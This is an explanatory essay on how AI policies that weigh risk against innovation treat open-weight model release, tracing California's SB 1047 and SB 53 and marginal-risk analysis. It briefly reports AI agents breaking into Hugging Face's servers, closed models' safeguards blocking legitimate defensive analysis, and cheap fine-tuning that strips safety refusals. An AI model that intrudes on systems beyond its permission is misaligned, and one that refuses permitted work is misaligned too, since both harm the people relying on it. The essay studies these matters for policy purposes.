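# How policies that combine risk mitigation with innovation promotion treat open-weight model release

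## What open-weight release is, and why governments both want and fear it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the public can download, run and modify. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and then has little practical control over who uses them or for what. Many governments want the research and new business that may follow, since published weights let universities, small firms and poorer countries work with systems they could never afford to build. But governments also want to keep AI from helping people break into computer networks or make weapons, which is harder when no single company can shut the model off.

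### What weights are, and what a download allows

Models of this kind are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them using examples until the outputs are right often enough. Everything the trained model can do, from French grammar to organic chemistry, comes from these weights, so anyone who has them and fairly ordinary software to run them has the model.

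Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes powerful hardware or the money to rent it. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, and the file can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI put online in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the full file at about 5.6 terabytes and a compressed version at about 1.4, both far too large for one machine with a consumer graphics card. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors, and sixteen at full precision, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Meta designed its smaller Muse Glimmer for a Mac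 or a PC with a single graphics card, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

Most people use AI through an app or through software that sends requests to a programming interface, while the model stays on the developer's computers. A copy of the weights allows four things that this arrangement either rules out or leaves under the provider's control.

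Someone who has the weights can run the model privately. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to an outside company, and a clinic without reliable internet can still use the model. The provider also cannot raise the price or withdraw the model. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its interface, every application built on them had to move to another model or break, according to AI Central.

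Anyone who has the weights can also inspect the model. Researchers who study how a network arrives at its answers need to see the numbers inside it, which an interface that returns only text does not show.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an existing model, at a small fraction of the original cost. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to AI Central, a cheap form of fine-tuning takes hours on one high-end graphics processor, though the largest models need far more than that. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the altered model on their own computers and can cut the customer off.

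Finally, the holder can redistribute the model, in its original form or after changes. One person's modification can thus become everybody's.

### Between closed models and open source

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, means that the code, information about the training data and a free licence come with the weights. Open-weight models lie between the two. Bengio and colleagues set out a finer scale, on which the first four levels all count as closed:

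| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| App or website | Use the model through the developer's own product | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's computers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
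| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study how the developer made the model, and use it within the limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Study, use, modify and share everything | OLMo (AI2) |

An open-weight release leaves out the training data and training code that a fully open release includes. Without the data, as AI Central points out, users cannot find out which sources went into the model, check them for bias or judge whether they expose users to copyright claims. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the model from scratch without the training code.

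Licences differ as well. Moonshot lets people use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists two conditions. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Amazon requires Ergo's users to follow an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Neither licence is free in the strict sense. Politicians and the public commonly call all of these models "open source", which causes trouble when a law grants privileges to open source and a company with a restrictive licence claims them.

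### Why governments want open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the benefits of open-weight release into four kinds: scrutiny, research, adoption and innovation, and the spread of power. This list calls for some caution because one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that publishes its own open-weight models. The other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety. But Bengio and colleagues, who sell no models and had advisers from more than 30 countries, name much the same benefits.

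With open weights, outsiders can scrutinize a model. They can check the developer's claims, look for bugs and biases, and test how well the model resists attacks made with the tools real attackers would have. Bengio and colleagues add that having more testers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a serious flaw.

Open-weight release lets a university group that could never train a leading model start from a published one, and lets other researchers repeat the group's experiments on the same weights. Experiments on a closed model can become impossible to repeat if the company changes or retires it.

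The benefits for adoption and innovation come from what people build with open models. Developers have reason to adapt these models to uses that a large company may not find worthwhile, such as minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Open models can also help defend against computer attacks. In 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. Their safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. The open-weight models worked, though this is a single incident and the providers of closed models could in principle make exceptions for defenders.

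The last kind of benefit is political. If a few companies in one or two countries hold all the capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and goodwill. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that "an extreme concentration of power seems inherently problematic" as a route to safety. He published the essay on the day Meta released an open model, but two months later Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons. The argument does not depend on Zuckerberg's consistency, and governments without a leading AI company of their own have good reason to take it seriously.

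### Why governments fear them

Closed models can do harm too, and their users sometimes get around the safeguards. Three features set open weights apart.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A hosting site can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites, and a determined person will find one. The developer also can't fix the copies people already have. It can only publish a new version and hope they switch, whereas the provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once.

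A developer cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. According to CBS News, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and reported them. It could do this because every request passed through its computers. With a downloaded model, there are no accounts to ban and no records for the developer to search, so misuse may go unnoticed and officials have poor data on how common it is.

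Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, say, a chemical weapon, but anyone who can change a model's behaviour can remove those refusals. Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive such changes, but Tse and colleagues judge that the current ones typically fail. The skill and equipment required may limit the danger at first, since only well-resourced groups can retrain the largest models. But one such group can pass its altered copy on to people with no skill. Tse and colleagues also point out that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards by accident.

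A developer can respond by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot did this with material on computer security. By Moonshot's own account, the published Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the problems in one test of computer security skills, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, which suggests that most of the skill remained. Such skills have practical consequences. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* included a report that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

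AI companies openly disagree about how far the benefits offset these risks. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that conceded "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models strengthen defenders and expose weaknesses so that people can fix them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded days later that he did not expect open weights to make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia makes the chips that open models run on and Anthropic charges for access to closed models.

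### Two duties and one download

A dual mandate is a law, order or policy that directs government both to mitigate AI risk and to promote innovation or research. In much of AI policy, officials can pursue the two aims through separate measures, such as a safety rule for hospitals and a research grant, but open weights make that much harder.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. A university laboratory downloads it to find and repair faults in hospital systems, and a criminal group downloads it to find the same faults and demand ransoms. If the model were closed, the developer could have tried to give the laboratory access while keeping the criminals out. OpenAI did this in November 2026, when it limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits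 Cyber Model* reports. Once the weights are public, the developer can't screen who uses them, so an official who allows the release can't help the laboratory without also helping the criminals. The harm that a release adds beyond what criminals could already do with other models and tools is its marginal risk.

Bengio and colleagues describe the policy question as a choice between special requirements for open-weight models and special exemptions for them. In practice a government has more options than that, and it can combine several of them:

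- It can forbid the publication of weights, for all models or only for the most capable.
- It can license release, so that a developer needs an official permit before the weights go out.
- It can test models before release, or make developers do so, with or without the power to stop what fails.
- It can stay silent and leave the matter to developers and to general law.
- It can exempt open-weight models from duties that closed models bear. The administration of President Donald Trump did something close to this in August 2026, when it told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to Business Standard.
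- It can fund open models, with money, data or computing time.
- It can release a model itself, through a public laboratory.

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through an interface, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. A government could require this kind of staged release. The precautions must all come before the full weights are published, however, because the model can't be retrieved afterward, as with any other open-weight release.

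A government's choice also binds only the developers within its reach, and in late 2026 every country gets many of the leading open models from abroad. Chinese companies have led for most of the year. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM as the front-runners, and DeepSeek belongs with them. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, which bases its ranking on real users' sessions. American companies responded with Meta's Muse Spark Open and models from Nvidia and the start-up Reflection in October, then Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. Ergo came first among American open models in Amazon's own tests, but Mint notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on three of the published comparisons. Europe's main entry is Large 4, from the French company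 Mistral. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, so decisions about open weights now apply to models nearly as capable as the strongest available.

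## How one mandate can hold two aims

A law that only names the two duties of a dual mandate gives officials no rule for releases where those duties conflict. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated the difficulty with the most capable models of the day: "A frontier model could help cure disease or design the next pandemic." Lawmakers can combine the two aims in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof and what happens when nobody can meet it.

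### Weighing, limits, defaults and separate bodies

Officials can weigh the two aims against each other. They estimate the benefit of a release and its expected harm (each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up), and they approve the release if the benefit is larger. This comparison puts the burden of proof on neither side. When evidence is missing, however, officials still have to enter a figure. If they count an unmeasured harm as zero, the release goes ahead, but they may block it if they count unmeasured benefits as zero. The benefits of open weights are hard to measure because the developer doesn't know who uses the model.

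A law can also set a safety limit and promote innovation within it. Above the limit, no benefit is large enough to justify release. The developer usually has to prove before release that the model stays under the limit, so missing evidence means delay. This protects the public against a rare disaster that averaging harms and benefits would hide. The standard of proof matters, because showing that a model lacks a dangerous skill is much harder than showing that it has one. Even if testers find nothing, a more skilled tester might, so a law that demanded certainty would block nearly every release.

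Under permission by default, a release is lawful until the government proves that it is dangerous, so it goes ahead when evidence is missing. American software companies are used to this rule. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI developers, credited the country's success in technology partly to businesses' freedom to research and publish before regulation applied to them. The rule works less well for open weights, because proof of danger may arrive only after release, when nobody can take the weights back. Before release, the developer holds most of the evidence and may have little reason to look for more. A government that wants to rely on this rule needs a way to obtain that evidence.

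Finally, a government can give each aim to a different body, such as a science agency that funds models and a safety agency that tests them. Each body then argues only for its own aim. When evidence is missing, the safety agency will probably ask for more tests and the science agency will probably want to proceed. Such disagreement is tolerable while the two use different tools, but an open-weight release is a single act, so one view has to prevail. If the safety agency holds a veto, the government has in effect adopted a safety limit. If a minister hears both and decides, the government is weighing the two aims. If the safety agency may intervene only with proof, the rule is permission by default. Separate bodies bring expertise and keep the agency that promotes a model from judging its safety, but they postpone the choice of a rule until the first serious dispute.

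Real policies mix these arrangements. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts many open models from some duties but withdraws the exemption above a risk threshold. The US executive order of October 2023 called for a study of open weights before any restrictions.

### Two invented models

Suppose officials must decide on two open-weight releases. Model A has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 60, and its worst case exceeds the safety limit. Model B has a benefit of 20 and an expected harm of 15, and its worst case is below the limit. The numbers are invented and could be in any unit that allows benefit and harm to be compared.

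Officials who weigh benefits against risks will approve both models but prefer A, whose net gain is 40, compared with 5 for B. Officials who apply the limit will reject A and approve B, giving up most of the expected gain to rule out the worst case.

Suppose 10 of A's 60 in expected harm comes from ordinary misuse and the other 50 from a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 5,000 in harm. A passes the weighing only if the chance of disaster is below 1.8%, the point at which expected harm (10 plus 1.8% of 5,000) equals the benefit of 100. For a new kind of model, it seems doubtful that anyone could tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so the result would depend on a figure that nobody can check.

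A limit on the worst case alone doesn't need that figure, but it would reject A even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, and few people would want that. A workable limit therefore has to include a probability, for instance by forbidding any release with more than a one in 10,000 chance of a loss above 1,000. Officials must then estimate that chance for each release, but the law has already set how much risk is too much.

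A rule that permits release by default could allow or block the release of A, depending on how much proof it requires. If the government must show that harm has already happened, developers can release both models, and A may do 5,000 in harm before the government has its proof. If the government must show that expected harm exceeds benefit, developers can still release A, because its expected harm of 60 is less than its benefit of 100. If the government only needs competent testers to demonstrate the dangerous capability, it can block A. A law that says only "restrict on evidence of danger" could mean any of these.

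With separate agencies, the science agency backs A and the safety agency opposes it, so the outcome depends on which one makes the final decision. B could be blocked too, because a safety agency with no duty to count benefits has little reason to accept 15 units of harm.

### SB 1047: a limit and a computing cluster in one bill

California tried to write both aims into a single act. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), began with findings about medicine and wildfire forecasting as well as biological weapons. Legislators wanted California to have the benefits "while avoiding the most severe risks".

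To promote innovation, the bill provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The safety duties fell on developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. The operations figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described covered models as so advanced that nobody yet knew of one.

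Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. The bill thus set a safety limit and promoted innovation within it. The word "unreasonable" still allowed some weighing of costs against risks, because courts usually consider what a precaution would have cost when they decide what is reasonable. The two halves were also unequal, because the safety duties bound developers directly, whereas the CalCompute provisions would take effect only if legislators later funded them, and would first produce a plan.

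### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the California Legislature's draft of April 2024, this meant stopping the model, including "all copies and derivative models", on all computers held by "a person", which the draft defined as almost any individual or private organization. Read literally, the draft required a developer who had published weights to be able to switch off a stranger's copy, which is impossible.

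A developer could avoid this duty by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications, and certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. At that stage, a developer that lacked the evidence to rule out such a capability remained subject to the duty.

Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in steps. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an amendment that excluded models whose owner licenses them to anyone, as the usual open licences do. Later in June the Assembly committee removed the limited duty exemption. It also restricted the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", and told the open-source community it could "rest easy" about kill switches. But the June text still listed "a covered model" without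 limiting it to models the developer controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concludes that this wording could have caused confusion until August, when legislators added the same limit there. The final text required a developer to be able to stop training and shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies controlled by others.

Besides the shutdown duty, the developer had to take reasonable care to put in safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm. This duty was not expressly limited to copies under the developer's control. The ban on release also applied if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A developer who published weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies,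 but might have been held responsible for how those people used them.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned version

The April draft of SB 1047 treated every modified copy of a model as a derivative, no matter how much work had gone into it. The blogger Zvi explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that an intermediate draft set a threshold at a quarter of the original training computation and required developers to give others the information needed to calculate it. By June the threshold was 3×10²⁵ operations, and in August legislators added a second threshold, a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who exceeded both in fine-tuning a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties of one.

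The table shows how the final definitions would have applied to three fine-tuned versions of a covered model, assuming 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million.

| Fine-tuning | Status of the new version | Who had duties |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (4×10²⁵ operations) | New covered model | The person who fine-tuned it |
| $20 million (2×10²⁵ operations) | Derivative | The original developer |
| $5 million (5×10²⁴ operations) | On a literal reading, neither | Not the person who fine-tuned it; the original developer's position is unclear |

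The last row looks like a drafting slip. In June, the definition of a derivative included every version fine-tuned with up to 3×10²⁵ operations. In August, legislators added the $10 million cost to that definition as well, and so appeared to leave out all the cheaper versions. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the $10 million figure would free people who fine-tune on a small budget from any obligation. That purpose gives no reason to release the original developer from its own obligations.

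The gap matters because the modifications people most fear are cheap. According to Brookings, determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court might have used other provisions to close the gap. The developer's testing had to cover the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. Legislators also told courts to interpret the bill liberally to serve its purposes.

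### What open-model developers objected to

Much of the opposition concerned control. In May 2024 SIIA (2024), a software industry association writing for a coalition, complained that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li similarly argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the US ecosystem* (Li, 2024) that no developer can predict every use of a model. She added that people would hesitate to build on a program that somebody might delete, and that students and universities would suffer most. The text at the time could be read as allowing such deletion, though the final amendments ruled out that reading. Her point about prediction was weaker, since the bill required only reasonable steps against a short list of extreme harms.

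Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or host open models, praised CalCompute but objected to SB 1047's safety duties. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. But a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, while the bill concerned models that materially help with mass killing. The organizations were right that a duty to prevent misuse is a heavier burden for a developer who cannot watch users than for one who can. Supporters could answer that the heavier burden is justified because the danger is greater too. Much of the dispute over the bill was about whether equal treatment means giving every developer the same duty or requiring the same level of safety from each.

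According to Brookings, the law placed duties only on a "developer", and a small company that adapted a published model was not one. Brookings therefore rejects as a misreading Andreessen Horowitz's claim that anyone who altered a covered model in any way would come under the law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that opponents' main fear was an indirect effect, that Meta and others would stop publishing weights to reduce their own liability and leave start-ups with nothing to build on.

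The August amendments addressed several of these complaints. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance". The attorney general could seek the main civil penalties only after actual harm or when there was an imminent threat. Legislators also specified that a harm counted only if the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin explains that if a criminal modified a safe model but could have built the dangerous one from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable.

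Wiener maintained that these changes protected open development. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), he argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening people who build on open models. His argument seems fair with regard to those people, but anyone who published the weights of a very dangerous model still faced a real burden. Brookings accepts that a jury might find such a release careless, but adds that existing negligence law might lead to the same result.

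By August, missing evidence no longer counted automatically against the developer, since the attorney general would have to prove a violation in court. Not knowing about a risk was still a poor defence, because a court could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks when judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power, when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He argued that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its strict standards would cover even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open weights or modified copies, so we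 cannot tell from the message whether he accepted the complaints of open-model developers.

Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he called for a "delicate balance" and refused to accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. House Science Committee Democrats had already told the speaker of the Assembly that the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill were badly underdeveloped. Newsom's demand for evidence is reasonable, but he did not say how much would be enough. The veto left in place the existing rule of permission by default. In a statement published by Wiener's office, Calvin called this a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

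### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to supply the missing analysis. Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group's report emphasized protecting whistleblowers and aligning with leading safety practices, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The comparison below uses the final texts of both bills. The text of SB 53 comes from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site.

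| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing cluster | Plan for CalCompute, if funded | Plan for CalCompute, if funded |
| Shutdown capability | Required for copies the developer controls | No such duty |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Copies that others modify | Duty of reasonable care for derivatives | No separate duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
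| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53.

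The new law applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators defined "deploy" to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. By the time of release, the developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer.

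Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. When these developers release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

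SB 53 imposes few duties on a developer after it publishes a model's weights. The developer's framework must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights", but this requirement doesn't cover published ones. The developer must also report serious incidents when it discovers them, though it will often learn of incidents involving downloaded models from the news. On the most natural reading, people who fine-tune the published model have no duties unless they too have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators thus mostly left responsibility for modified copies out of the law.

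SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks or face a penalty. If a company promises not to publish the weights of a model with certain capabilities, the attorney general can enforce that promise. But the company decides what to promise, and one that wants to publish freely has good reason to promise little. In effect, the law permits release by default and makes developers supply some of the evidence that might later support a stricter rule. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for more legislation.

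### Whether "balance" decides anything

SB 53's findings state that AI policy "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". A critic could object that this principle gives neither aim priority, so officials can reach any result and call it balance afterwards. The argument over SB 1047 gives this objection some force, because an appeal to balance could not show that any of the following positions was wrong. Li opposed the bill, appealing to both innovation and appropriate restrictions. Bengio (2024), the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, supported it because he thought it would advance both safety and long-term innovation. Newsom spoke of balance and vetoed it.

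Defenders of the language can reply that strictly ranking the two aims would be worse. If safety always came first, a tiny added risk would outweigh a cure for a common disease, and if innovation always came first, no safety rule could be adopted. Any sensible ranking needs exceptions, and someone has to judge when they apply. Courts have also managed without a strict ranking under the standard of reasonable care, which Brookings points out has hundreds of years of precedent.

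The reply works better for courts than for governors and agencies. A judge normally has to give reasons and follow earlier cases, and the losing side can appeal. An official who cites balance to approve one model and then to reject a similar one may face none of these constraints. Legislators can keep the flexibility and still limit the discretion by stating who bears the burden of proof and what an official must assume when evidence is missing, and by requiring officials to publish the estimates they relied on. If an official had to publish "benefit 100, expected harm 60, worst case above the limit", others could at least dispute the figures.

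### Whether the aims conflict at all

Another objection is that the problem is overstated because safety and innovation seldom conflict. People adopt technology they trust, and they trust it more if they can see that someone has tested it. The legislators behind SB 53 drew on this idea when they found that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. A hospital choosing between two open models, for example, may well prefer the one with published test results. The findings do not measure this effect, but it is plausible, and the history of SB 1047 offers some support. Some of that bill's opponents liked the computing cluster, and few of the objections concerned safety testing as such. The open-model organizations went further and argued that openness itself improves safety.

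All this suggests that conflicts are less common than the public quarrel made them seem. But trust affects only willing adopters. A criminal who wants Model A for its dangerous capability will download it whether or not its developer has published a careful report. If such a report raises A's benefit from 100 to 130, the worst-case harm stays at 5,000 and A remains above the limit. The developer could bring A below the limit only by adding safeguards that survive modification or by withholding the weights.

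Trust could also give developers a reason for caution, since a disaster involving one open model might turn the public against all open models. But a single developer gains the full commercial benefit of its own release and bears only part of the damage to everyone's reputation, so it may take a risk that developers as a group would reject. A government that relied on trust to reconcile the two aims would still need a rule for such a developer.

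## Marginal risk: what a release adds to dangers that already exist

Suppose the expected harm of 60 from the hypothetical Model A counts every crime that people would commit with it. Some of those people would have committed the same crime without it, by using another model or spending longer with a search engine. If such crimes account for 45 of the 60, releasing Model A adds only 15. This is the model's marginal risk, and it is all the harm a government would prevent by blocking the release.

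The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. The difference can be negative, because a release may help defenders more than attackers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Bengio, defines marginal risk to cover releases that decrease a risk as well as those that increase it.

Nobody can measure marginal risk directly, because only one of the two worlds, with the release or without it, will exist. Analysts instead compare the model with a baseline, which is something people can already use. Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from the choice of baseline.

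### Three baselines

Comparing a new model with open models that are already public shows what the release adds for someone who would otherwise download one of those. An analyst can also compare it with closed models, either those already on sale or the same model offered only through an interface. A comparison with tools that don't use AI, such as web search, textbooks and ordinary software, shows what AI as a whole adds but is little help in judging any one release.

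The same model's marginal risk can differ widely depending on what it is compared with. Take a new open image generator that users could fine-tune to make fake sexual images of a real person. People have long made such images with Photoshop, but that takes skill, whereas anyone can use a published fine-tuned model, so the new generator adds a lot of risk by comparison. It also adds a lot compared with closed generators, whose providers can enforce rules against such images. But many open generators already run on a phone or a laptop, and in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) expect people to keep misusing them whatever safeguards future models have. Compared with those generators, one more of similar quality probably adds very little risk.

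Each answer fits a different decision. A legislature deciding how to treat open image models as a class should compare a world with them to a world without them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of the class was considerable. A developer choosing between publishing the weights and offering an interface should compare those two options. An official ruling on a single release should compare it to the most dangerous alternative that the likely offender could actually get and operate. That official might correctly find almost no marginal risk in each new model, even though the class does serious harm.

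Using closed models as a baseline requires some care. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users sometimes get around their safeguards. But providers can still fix closed models after release, so an open and a closed model that are equally dangerous when tested may pose very different dangers a year later.

### Six steps for judging a misuse

Kapoor and colleagues, some of whom worked for organizations that build or host open models, turned the idea into a six-step method. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Analysts apply the steps separately to each kind of misuse. The table shows the two cases that Kapoor and colleagues worked through.

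| Step | What the analyst sets out | Finding weaknesses in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states automate the search | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much danger there is without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one chat bot produced over 100,000 images |
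| Existing defences | How society already limits the harm | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Online platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of added risk | What open models change | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases, with clear harm to victims |
| Ease of defending | How well defenders could respond | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, though authorities can act against models tailored to this use |
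| Assumptions | What would overturn the result | Defenders keep their better tools and invest in using them | Models already published stay in circulation |
| Verdict in 2024 | | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The steps help people identify where they disagree. One person may say open models are dangerous because they can give accurate information about pathogens, and another may reply that the same information is on the internet. Both accept that the models can provide it, but they disagree about the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues also object to grouping different threats under "cybersecurity". Writing malicious software, for instance, needs its own analysis, because the finding of low marginal risk covers only the search for software weaknesses.

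The reasons given for that verdict in 2024 no longer hold, though an analyst repeating the exercise now might still decide that defenders come out ahead. The verdict rested partly on the absence of any known malicious use and partly on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, GLM 5.3 has reportedly turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, although defenders have gained too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in.

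When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. Nor does it show that the risk is low. Where the law permits release by default, however, a lack of evidence has the same effect as evidence of low risk, because release remains legal in both cases.

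Kapoor and colleagues list further limits of the method. It offers no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release, so it can't determine whether a developer should publish. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems seize control. Tse and colleagues also exclude loss of control from their framework, but on marginal-risk grounds, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than a closed release would.

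Describing the attacker may be the step analysts most often skimp on. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague. Zhang proposes that, before testing, they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The same model could add a great deal to what a novice can do and nothing to what a government weapons programme can do, so a figure for marginal risk means little unless readers know which attacker it applies to.

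### From consensus to "one approach"

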